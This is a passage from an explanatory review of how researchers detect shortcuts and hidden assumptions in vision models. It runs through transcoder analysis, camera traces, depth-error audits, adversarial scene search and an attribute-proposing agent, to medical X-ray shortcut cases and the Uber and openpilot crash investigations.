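To find a shortcut, Chen and colleagues choose a feature that strongly supports a class, then look for earlier features that have a high weight to it but seldom occur with it in images of that class. They draw these images from three datasets to reduce the effect of any one dataset's biases. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, they found that graffiti was a shortcut for the class "freight car" and bird feeders were one for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by other means, so the results are probably correct. But two classes are too few to estimate how many shortcuts the method misses or how often it gives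 false alarms. Chen and colleagues also warn that interference can produce large weights between unrelated features, which would look much like shortcuts.

The definition of a causal feature is also a problem. The method counts a feature as causal, meaning a legitimate basis for the answer, if it has a high weight and occurs in most images of a class. It can single out graffiti because many freight cars have none. But nearly every photograph of a car, in any collection, shows it on the ground, so the method would accept ground contact as legitimate even though cars are not always on the ground.

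Chen and colleagues also used the transcoder to correct a CLIP model on Waterbirds. They chose which features to remove by comparing those active in training images with water backgrounds to those active in training images with land backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds in front of land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds in front of land. The improvement shows that they could weaken a shortcut they already knew about, but not that they could have discovered it. Here they also summed each feature over all image positions, which keeps the graphs readable but loses where the feature appeared.

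### Traces of the camera

All these methods end with a person inspecting something, such as a heat map or a set of patches, so they work poorly for cues that people can't see. For example, a vision encoder can learn to recognise the traces that cameras and editing software naturally leave in images. Stojnić and colleagues studied these traces as well as the JPEG traces they planted in ImageNet.

These traces can become a shortcut because people photograph different things in different ways. In about 40 million web images with camera records, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. A network that learns to match pictures to captions could therefore get some help from traces of the camera settings.

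To test whether the link causes the dependence, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which camera settings and subject were linked weakly, normally or strongly. They trained the same type of network on each set. Given a picture, each network then had to find another of the same subject, taken with a different type of camera, among unrelated pictures. If a network ignores the camera, its results shouldn't depend on which camera took the unrelated pictures. The network trained on the strongly linked set showed the most dependence, which is good evidence that the training data caused it.

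No explanation tool discovered this cue. Earlier researchers had asked whether encoders could identify the camera, and had trained classifiers to read named settings from the encoders' features. A saliency map would probably not have helped, because the traces are spread across the whole picture, as the blur was in Adebayo and colleagues' test. Patches with the same trace would look like a random selection to a person.

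A developer who identifies one cue may be able to weaken the whole family it belongs to, including cues that nobody has named. Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide JPEG settings. This also made the encoders less sensitive to other traces, including those of the camera. In a separate experiment, they trained a network with random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion, which reduced its sensitivity to both kinds of trace. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

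They did not test depth networks, but camera traces could matter there too, because the ground rule and the size rule both need the focal length. A network that inferred the focal length from such traces could misjudge distances after an app resized or recompressed the picture.

### Named causes of depth errors

In depth estimation, researchers often attribute errors to causes such as a reflective surface or a thin object. *Plausible Is Not Proven*, published in November 2026, tested whether such explanations are correct. Its audit finds regions of a depth map where the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of 1.25, after adjusting scale and shift, and either assigns each region one of five causes or leaves it as ambiguous. The researchers ran the audit on eight models, but did the most detailed tests on the smallest version of Depth Anything V2, which had 6,325 failure regions on the NYU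 Depth V2 test images.

For four of the causes, the audit uses a simple formula with at most three measurements, such as how much of the region lies on a depth edge. The researchers compared the audit's labels with existing annotations of the images, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also asked five people to choose a cause for each of 300 regions without seeing the audit's answer. For each label, the table shows how often the people's consensus matched the audit when it gave that label, and how often they chose that label overall.

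| Label | Annotations, NYU | Annotations, rendered scenes | Consensus agreed | Consensus chose it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of an object | 0.85 | 0.81 | 28% | 21% |
| Thin object | 0.73 | 0.81 | 25% | 33% |
| Surface without texture | 0.58 | 0.50 | 50% | 23% |
| Reflection | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3% | 10% |
| Poor lighting | not tested | not tested | 12% | 5% |

Overall, the audit agreed with the consensus on 22% of regions, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05. The people also disagreed with one another, and three of the five had co-written the paper, so their consensus is not a firm standard. But kappa was no higher (0.04) when the researchers used only the three people who agreed most.

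The reflection label shows how an explanation can look right for the wrong reason. It matched the annotations well on NYU Depth V2 but failed on rendered scenes. Its formula relied most on missing readings from the depth sensor, which often fails on mirrors and windows. Rendered scenes have no sensor, so they have no missing readings. Removing shiny highlights from the rendered images helped most in the regions that had more of them, so reflections do seem to cause errors, but the label didn't find those regions.

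The researchers also edited images to remove a supposed cause and checked whether the labelled regions improved more than similar unlabelled ones. Enlarging the input helped at the edges of objects, but the tests for thin objects, poor lighting and missing texture showed no reliable effect. The one positive result was exploratory, because the researchers had changed the comparison regions after an earlier test found nothing. The negative results don't rule out a cause, since the edit may not have removed it.

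Finally, they retrained part of the model with extra weight on the regions that the audit had labelled. Ordinary retraining reduced the average error near the edges of objects from 11.4% to 9.3%, but retraining with extra weight on regions labelled as edges reduced it only to 11.3%. The extra weight did reduce errors in those regions of the training images, which suggests that the model had memorised them. Many of the edge errors were also only a pixel or two wide, so the model may have been learning inaccuracies in the measured depths.

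The audit could not have found whether a model relied on height in the frame, because the researchers left image position out of the measurements. They were concerned that height would help to predict walls and ceilings without measuring their texture. This was reasonable for the labels they wanted, but it excluded the cue that van Dijk and de Croon had found to matter most. If a model placed a raised object 43% too far away, as the ground rule does, the error would exceed the audit's limit. The audit could then leave the region as ambiguous or give it a label such as an edge or a thin object, but it had no label for an object that doesn't touch the ground.

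## Automated search for scenes and attributes that break a model

The audit in *Plausible Is Not Proven* examined errors on a fixed set of photographs. If an assumption fails in one image in 10,000, such a set may not include any image where it fails. Automated search makes new test images instead. A rendering program turns numbers, such as the position of a chair and the angle of the light, into a picture with a known correct answer. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers to make the model's error as large as possible.

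This kind of adversarial search changes the scene, while the better-known attacks change individual pixels by amounts people can hardly see. A camera is very unlikely to produce such a pixel pattern by chance. Scene changes can correspond to real situations, such as a bus lying on its side, and they come with a description that people can understand.

### Buses in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched for poses in which an image classifier fails to recognise familiar objects. They bought 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. Six numbers set an object's pose, three for its position and three for its rotation. The background was plain, and the object's shape and colours stayed the same. If $R(w)$ is the picture for pose $w$ and $f_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a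 wrong label $t$, the search looks for

$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w)).$$

One method tried poses at random. Another changed each number slightly, measured how $f_t$ changed, and moved in the direction that increased it. Given a wrong label as the target, random search reached it in 78% of attempts and the guided method in 92%. Random search did so well because most poses produced wrong answers. For the median object, Inception-v3, a standard classifier, gave the right label in only 3.09% of random poses. It was right for 83% of ordinary views of the same 3D models, so poor rendering can't explain the failures.

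The 3.09% figure depends on the range of poses tested. Some objects were at least 3.5 times as far from the camera as in the ordinary views, and so looked small. But the classifier was also sensitive to small changes in pose. The smallest forward or backward tilt from a recognised pose that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees.

The failures were spread almost evenly over all positions and angles, while the correct answers clustered around a few angles and short distances. This suggests that the classifier depends on objects being fairly large in the picture and in a usual orientation. The classifier recognised ball-like objects in far more poses, which supports this explanation because they look much the same from every side.

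Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of a sample of confident failures fooled another network, AlexNet. This is weak evidence that the networks share an assumption, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more informative because it failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

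Training on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in training. When the researchers added images of the 30 objects in strange poses to AlexNet's training set, its error on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned what the 30 objects look like in strange poses, but had hardly learned to ignore orientation in general.

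Some current models still have trouble with rotation, though in a different task. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open vision-language models on pairs of pictures. On average, the models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had rotated, but 37.1% of the time about whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees. On the second question, guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%.

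### Searching for the worst scene

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) searches over whole scenes for ones that make a model fail, then uses those failures for training. Its optimiser can change every aspect of a scene together, whereas Nugent's earlier benchmark, Procedural Depth Evaluation, changed one at a time.

Let $u$ be a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The generator, a program, turns it into an image $x_u$ and the right answer $y_u$. For a network with weights $\theta$, the worst-case error is

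$$W(\theta) = \sup_{u\in[0,1]^d} L\big(f_\theta(x_u), y_u\big),$$

where $L$ measures the error on one image and $\sup$ means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. An ordinary test estimates the average of $L$, which a rare failure hardly changes. Here one bad scene is enough to make $W$ large, however rare it is.

Nugent and Deng built scene generators for three kinds of task. In one, 25 numbers describe a wavy checkerboard surface and its lighting, and the network estimates which way the surface faces at each pixel. In another, 13 or 69 numbers describe a room, and the network marks the pixels that belong to a chair. In the third, 49 numbers describe a room with a person in it, and the network estimates the positions of the person's joints.

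Their training method, Simple-PAT, uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It needs to know only how large each error is, so it works even when nobody can calculate how the error depends on the parameters. The search keeps 16 clouds of points in the space of possible scenes, each with a centre and a width for every parameter. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 14 scenes from each cloud and another 32 at random from the whole space, which makes 256.
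2. Render the scenes, run the network on them and measure the errors.
3. Use the errors to move each cloud towards scenes that were harder for the network, and to adjust its widths. The method pools two steps before each move, because the network is changing too and a hard scene may soon become easy.
4. Train the network on the same 256 images.
5. Every 40 steps, replace the four weakest clouds. A cloud counts as weak if it finds only small errors or lies close to another cloud.

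The random scenes keep ordinary cases in the training, and the last step prevents the clouds from all converging on the same failure. In a training run on the checkerboard task, the method sampled the most visited 0.1% of regions 176 times as often as uniform sampling would have.

Nugent and Deng compared five training methods, training five networks with each. After training, they attacked each network with a stronger search of 2 million scenes, for a total of 50 million. They then tested every network on the worst scenes found for the others. The table compares Simple-PAT with training on random scenes, where both used the same optimiser to adjust the weights. The chair errors are average penalties per pixel. A network that gave every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to a chair would score 0.69.

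| Task | Random training: median error | Largest in 65,536 random scenes | Worst found by search | Simple-PAT: median error | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 0.9° | 5.5° | 43.4° | 1.7° | 16.0° |
| Chair, 13 parameters | 0.000006 | 0.004 | 4.77 | 0.00002 | 0.72 |
| Chair, 69 parameters | 0.00002 | 0.016 | 2.50 | 0.00006 | 0.81 |
| Joint positions | 16 mm | 114 mm | 569 mm | 27 mm | 320 mm |

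A large random test gave almost no sign of the failures. In the simpler chair task, the worst scene found by search had an error about 1,200 times the largest error in the random test. If 65,536 random scenes contain no failure of a given size, failures of that size probably occur in fewer than about 1 in 22,000 scenes.

Simple-PAT reduced the worst error by a factor of 3.15 on average (a geometric mean over the four tasks), or 2.63 compared with the best alternative on each task. The alternatives drew random scenes and gave more weight to the hardest ones in each batch, which can't help much when a batch rarely contains a serious failure. However, Simple-PAT raised the median error in all four tasks, and the remaining failures are still severe. An average joint error of 32 cm is too large for most purposes, and both chair results are worse than predicting a 50% probability for every pixel.

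### When the search itself fails

A low worst-case error can mean that the model is good or that the search missed its failures. For Simple-PAT networks on the larger chair task, the worst error found by each network's own search averaged 0.35. Testing each network on scenes from the other networks' searches raised this average to 0.81.

The design of the generator also affects what a search can find. In an early version, moving or resizing an object also changed its colour, seemingly at random, so nearby points in the parameter space could give very different pictures. On the simpler chair task, searches run on each network found an average worst error of only 0.17, but scenes found by searching on other networks raised it to 1.66. After Nugent and Deng made the colours independent of position, the two figures were 0.64 and 0.72.

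The researchers also searched for failures in three foundation models, which had not been trained on these images. MoGe-2 estimates scene geometry, SAM 3 marks the objects that a text prompt names, and SAM 3D Body estimates human poses.

| Model and task | Median error | Largest in 65,536 random scenes | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2, surface direction | 18.9° | 52.0° | 69.8° |
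| SAM 3, chair, 13 parameters | 0.002 | 3.29 | 2.98 |
| SAM 3, chair, 69 parameters | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| SAM 3D Body, joint positions | 68 mm | 841 mm | 1,020 mm |

The search for SAM 3D Body used 100,000 scenes, and the other searches used a million each. In the simpler chair task, random scenes revealed a larger error in SAM 3 than the search did, so even a million guided attempts can settle on scenes with smaller errors and miss larger ones.

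The SAM 3 results are more convincing evidence of a hidden weakness than the MoGe-2 results, because SAM 3 usually handled these pictures well. In the larger chair task, SAM 3 also failed on scenes that look easy to people. MoGe-2's typical error was already 19 degrees, so wavy checkerboards may just be unlike its training data. None of these tests measured distance.

### Scenes that the generator cannot make

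The search covers only scenes that the generator can produce. In the larger chair task, the program places up to eight objects on a 16 by 16 grid of floor positions. It can make a room crowded or oddly lit, but it can't place a chair in mid-air. For human poses, Nugent and Deng reduced a collection of recorded movements to twelve basic poses and removed the two that were upside down. A network could therefore depend on objects touching the floor or on people being upright, and neither Simple-PAT nor the 50 million test scenes would reveal it.

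Suppose a researcher used a similar generator to test a depth network that follows the ground rule, with the camera 1.65 m above the floor. If every object stands on the floor, the rule is correct and the optimiser finds no error. If the researcher adds a parameter for an object's height above the floor, the optimiser only has to increase it to find errors. The worst error is 6% if the height is limited to 0.1 m, 43% if the limit is 0.5 m, and 154% if it is 1 m. But the researcher has to think of adding the parameter, and the range they choose for it determines the worst error.

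Nugent and Deng restricted their scenes because the search will otherwise find pictures that don't contain enough information for a correct answer, and report errors that no model could avoid. For the same reason, they limited how much objects could hide one another. Providing enough information is especially difficult in depth estimation, because a raised chair can look the same as a larger chair standing farther away. To make the test fair, the generator would have to include a shadow on the floor, a pedestal or some other sign that the chair is raised.

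Other tools are also built to favour plausible scenes. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that supplies exact depth and object outlines. In one demonstration, an optimiser moved the camera around an object to find views in which the Segment Anything model outlined it badly. In another, a language model furnished a room and corrected implausible arrangements, such as a vase floating in mid-air. That correction makes sense for furnishing a room, but it removes the kind of image that would test the assumption of ground contact. A researcher who had thought of this test could still create it, because the simulator also lets a program place objects at chosen coordinates.

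### From failures to an assumption

A list of failures doesn't show what they have in common. Alcorn and colleagues could compare the angles of failures and successes because they had only six parameters. With 69 parameters, several may vary together, and an optimiser that stays near one failure will return many scenes that share features unrelated to the failure.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, study failures in networks that monitor a driver's head and face. They take real images on which a network fails and group them by which internal neurons mattered most to its answers. For each group, an evolutionary search looks for simulator settings that differ from one another as much as possible but still produce images similar to those in the group. Further searches produce similar images on which the network fails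 and others on which it succeeds.

A rule-learning program then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. It could produce a rule such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light at an angle above 45 degrees". The passing images help the program exclude irrelevant settings. For example, if all the failing images show blue-eyed people with turned heads, but the network succeeds on other blue-eyed people, the program can leave eye colour out of the rule. Accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the settings the rules identified, and retraining on images from those settings raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

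These rules can contain only the simulator's parameters. Suppose a generator sometimes puts a chair on a table but records only that a table is present. The rule would include the table, even though the model might be failing because the chair doesn't touch the floor. To find out which causes the failure, a researcher could place the table beside the chair, or raise the chair on something else.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose two checks on failures found by a search in *Where World Models Break*. They study world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. They first freeze the search results and rerun the failing cases with new random seeds, because a search for the largest error tends to pick cases where the error was large by chance. They then change one setting at a time by one step to see whether nearby cases also fail. In a simulated pushing task, the average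 error was 1.25 around the worst cases, 0.61 around middling cases and 0.55 around random ones. The failures therefore occupied small regions rather than isolated points.

Shi and colleagues point out that a valid case need not be common. A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in use, because the generator's settings don't follow real frequencies. Guided search isn't always worth its complexity. On the pushing task, their method reached a chosen error level within 64 attempts in 55% of runs, compared with 11% for random search, but on Atari games, random search or a standard optimiser did best.

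### An agent that proposes attributes

All these searches need someone to list the parameters beforehand. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose what to vary. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes and runs its own experiments. It has access to a vision model's score for one concept, such as "teddy bear", and looks for attributes that raise or lower the score when a teddy bear is present.

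The agent can look up the real photographs with the highest scores, create pictures from text, edit existing pictures and compare the scores. It lists several hypotheses, tests them, revises the list and then states a conclusion. To check the conclusion, another copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the ten that should score high include the suspected attribute. An image generator creates the pictures, and the vision model scores them.

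If the two sets of scores don't differ enough, the agent examines the mismatches and starts another round. In one case it concluded that a model favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The highest-scoring test pictures then showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. It usually stopped after two to four rounds. The maximum of ten rounds cost about $3.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues made 130 models with 18 types of known dependency. Each combines an object detector with a second network that recognises an attribute. For example, a bird detector gives its normal score if the background includes a beach and a reduced score otherwise. Other models depend on an object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of the person using it. Some have unusual dependencies, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores when the person wearing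 the tie is a woman.

Li and colleagues compared the agent with three alternatives. One described the highest-scoring images without experiments, another ran experiments but didn't check its conclusion, and the third chose the best of ten such unchecked conclusions. They used GPT-4 to judge which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 picked the agent's description in 59 to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference. The agent's conclusions also predicted the scores of new generated images better than the alternatives did. But that measure is almost the same as the check the agent uses to improve its conclusions, so this result is less independent evidence.

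The clearest gain from self-checking came on ten extra models that each depended on two attributes. Five required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The agent identified both in four of these, while the version without self-checking never did. The other five accepted either attribute, and the agent found both in only one. It often stopped after finding one explanation that worked. For the detector that accepted wooden benches or beach benches, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.

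Finding the benchmark's planted dependencies is probably easier than finding a shortcut that a network has learned by itself. Nearly all the planted dependencies have a short description, because the researchers used one to tell the second network what to look for. Real shortcuts can lack such a description. The blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' planted-cue tests can at least be named, but the traces a camera leaves in an image are much harder to describe or draw.

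### Pedestrians on crosswalks

Li and colleagues then used the agent on two existing models, CLIP and a version of YOLOv8 that they describe as a detector for autonomous driving. The agent concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers checked this and other conclusions on real photographs selected for having or lacking the relevant attribute. The table gives average scores, which are not comparable between CLIP and YOLOv8.

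| Model and concept | Attribute | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The crosswalk result appears in both generated and real pictures, so it is unlikely to come only from the image generator. But this doesn't prove that the stripes raise the score. A person on a crosswalk is often in full view, while a person elsewhere may be small or half hidden by a parked car. Such differences could also explain why the gap was twice as large in the real photographs. A better test would erase the stripes from a photograph and leave the pedestrian unchanged. The agent has an editing tool that could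 attempt this, but the scores in the table compare separate pictures.

The detector also doesn't need a crosswalk, because generated pedestrians without one still scored 0.33 on average. How many it would miss depends on the minimum score at which a car's software accepts a detection. The result is a good hypothesis for a controlled test, and it is important because drivers may not expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

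### Biases and missing truth in generated images

An image generator has its own learned biases. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when the agent's prompt was "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector also gives higher scores when the wearer is a man, the supposedly neutral pictures will score high, and the agent may not notice that nearly all of them show men.

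They tested this by changing "a person" to "a man" in a set share of the requests and to "a woman" in the rest. The agent found that the detector relied on men whatever the share, but the agent needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. In another test, they blanked half of the requests, which produced unrelated pictures. The agent noticed the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either ignored the pictures or tried something else, such as editing a real photograph.

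These tests are reassuring about errors visible in the pictures, but less so about attributes that the generator can't draw or the language model doesn't suggest. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The agent did worse on the models with unusual dependencies, which they attribute to the language model's priors.

Editing a real image instead of creating a new one doesn't fully remove the problem. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that a good counterfactual image should change only one concept and still look as if it came from the original data. These aims can conflict. If a photograph of a car is edited only to raise the car above the road, just one concept changes, but the result doesn't look like the original data, which contain no floating cars. An editing method that keeps its results realistic might put the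 car back on the road or add a truck underneath.

Generated pictures also lack ground-truth measurements. This matters little for a pedestrian detector, since anyone can see whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but a car in a generated picture has no true distance. An agent could find that a depth network's estimate changes when the car is raised, but couldn't calculate the new estimate's error. For that it would need a renderer, such as Ma and colleagues' simulator, which already lets language models control the scene. The simulator provides exact distances for the scene it renders, although a network's error may still partly reflect the difference between rendered images and photographs.

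### Counting attributes in real photographs

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines models that rank pictures by how well they match a text query. Instead of generating images, it starts with real photographs that all fit a concept, such as "person", and looks for attributes that are unusually common among the ones the model ranks highest.

A captioning model describes every photograph. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges words such as "TV" and "television". For each attribute $e$, the method then calculates

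$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

the difference between its frequency in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to filter out differences that could be due to chance.

The captioning model may have biases too. Suppose it mentions an attribute in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Parent and colleagues show that the expected measured difference is

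$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If 50% of the top pictures and 30% of all pictures show a smile, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.7 and 0.1, the measured difference is 12 percentage points instead of 20. The measured difference has the correct sign whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

The proof assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which may not be true. Suppose 30% of the pictures in each group show a smile, but the top-ranked pictures are clearer. If the captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures and 60% in the rest, and never mention a smile that isn't there, then 27% of the top-ranked pictures and 18% of the rest would have captions that mention a smile. The method would then find a preference for smiles that doesn't exist. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning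 models, which is some evidence against this problem, but all three could be better at describing clear pictures.

In one test, the model AIMv2 ranked photographs of faces for the query "person". Captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top pictures than in the whole collection, and captions mentioning a smile were 12.3 points more common. Across several models, 14 of 15 such differences had the same direction in a second collection of faces, so they are probably not specific to one set of photographs.

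Parent and colleagues also used the 16 attributes with the largest differences to predict which pictures would be in the top 5%. The predictions averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also scored 0.93 on pictures of jewellery, while four adapted methods scored 0.69 to 0.80. With only two attributes, however, SPELUNKA scored 0.56 on jewellery, lower than three of those methods.

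SPELUNKA uses real pictures and needs no hypothesis about a particular attribute, but it doesn't change the pictures, so it can't test whether a model favors smiling faces because of the smile or because smiling people tend to face the camera. Li and colleagues' agent can test such explanations by creating or editing pictures, so one could use SPELUNKA to find candidate explanations and the agent to test them.

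Both methods would probably miss a dependence on ground contact. People rarely mention in captions that a car touches the road, because they take it for granted. Even if every caption mentioned it, the attribute would appear in nearly 100% of both the top pictures and the collection, so $\Delta$ would be close to zero.

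## Failures observed in hospitals and on roads

SPELUNKA and the agent built by Li and colleagues can only find attributes that a language model puts into words. Hospitals and roads present conditions that no experimenter chose, so a failure there can expose an assumption that nobody had thought to test. But a learned assumption is usually only one of several possible explanations for a misread X-ray or a crash.

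How precisely investigators can identify the assumption behind a failure depends on their access to the system. If they have the model, they can change the suspected cue and check whether the output changes, which can show that the model relies on that cue. If they have only records of the failure, they may have grounds to suspect a learned assumption, or they may know only that one would be consistent with the facts.

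### A pneumonia model that could identify the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had about 158,000 images from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, separately and together, and held out the Indiana images for external testing.

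They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
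| Both | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the model trained on both scored 0.93, much higher than it did on either source alone. The reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai therefore supplied roughly 92% of the pooled images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

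$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac12\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86.$$

Identifying the hospital is therefore enough to get a respectable-looking score. The model scored 0.93 on the pooled test and 0.82 in Indiana, but it did no worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from Mount Sinai alone. Most of the drop probably reflects the loss of the hospital clue rather than poorer detection of disease in the lungs.

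To check that a network could identify the source of an X-ray, the researchers trained one to do it, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps suggested that it relied partly on the metal markers that radiographers use to label left and right, and partly on other areas of the image. The researchers also resampled the training data so that pneumonia was much more common at one source than at the other. This raised the pneumonia model's score on pooled images from those two sources, but not on images from Indiana.

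The resampling is good evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital as a cue. The evidence about the metal markers is weaker, because a heat map can highlight a marker that a model doesn't use, as Adebayo and colleagues found. The three sources also used different procedures to label their images, which could account for some of the differences between sites.

### COVID-19 models and the edges of the X-ray

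During the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. Every difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

They built two datasets in this way and trained networks on each. In-distribution tests again failed to reveal the problem, since the AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from different hospitals.

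DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the detectors used. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also text, left and right markers, and the borders of the image. The researchers trained another type of network to redraw an X-ray to look as if it came from the other class. The redrawn images often differed in the markers and in the patient's position, neither of which is a sign of the disease. The detectors' scores also changed when the researchers edited X-rays by hand, for example by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image.

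This case therefore provides stronger evidence about particular cues. The saliency maps highlighted candidate cues, and the edits showed that changing a candidate changed the model's answer. The maps could highlight these cues because they were visible, unlike blur or the traces a camera leaves.

Neither study describes harm to patients. The researchers built these models for research and tested them on stored images, so there was no manufacturer to respond. They could also retrain the models and run them as often as they liked, which investigators of a road crash usually can't do.

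### The pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

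The system's sensors, which included radar and a laser scanner as well as cameras, first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 m away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and could have stopped within about 30 m under hard braking. But the software changed its classification of her several times, labelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

Those changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its class and its past movement, and it discarded the record of that movement each time the class changed. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object with no history would stay where it was. So although she was steadily crossing the road, the software repeatedly predicted paths that did not lead in front of the car.

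Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have solved the problem. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that its design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, its response was delayed by a one-second pause that Uber had programmed to avoid emergency braking for false alarms.

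The accident report shows that people wrote this assumption about crosswalks into the software as a rule, so investigators could find it by examining the design. Li and colleagues' agent reported a crosswalk dependence in YOLOv8 that concerns the same situation, but YOLOv8's code doesn't mention crosswalks, so only experiments on its outputs could reveal the dependence.

A learned assumption might still have contributed to the Tempe crash. If few training examples showed a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, that could explain why the classifications kept changing. The published findings are compatible with this but don't establish it, and the missing prediction can be explained without it.

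The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber told the investigators that it had changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause. Engineers could make each of these repairs by changing a known part of the program, but to remove a learned dependence on crosswalks, they would have to alter the training and then test whether the dependence was gone.

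### Stopped vehicles and openpilot

Openpilot is driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. It runs on a small device that owners fit behind the windscreen of an ordinary car. It uses cameras to follow the lane and, in some cars, can also control the speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into openpilot on 21 September 2026. According to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven.

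In most driving, the vehicle directly ahead is moving at about the same speed as one's own car. A network trained on such driving could come to rely on this as a hidden prior, and then misjudge a vehicle that has stopped in the lane. NHTSA's early view, which Lambert quotes, is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That wording leaves open whether any failure was in detecting the vehicles or in responding to them.

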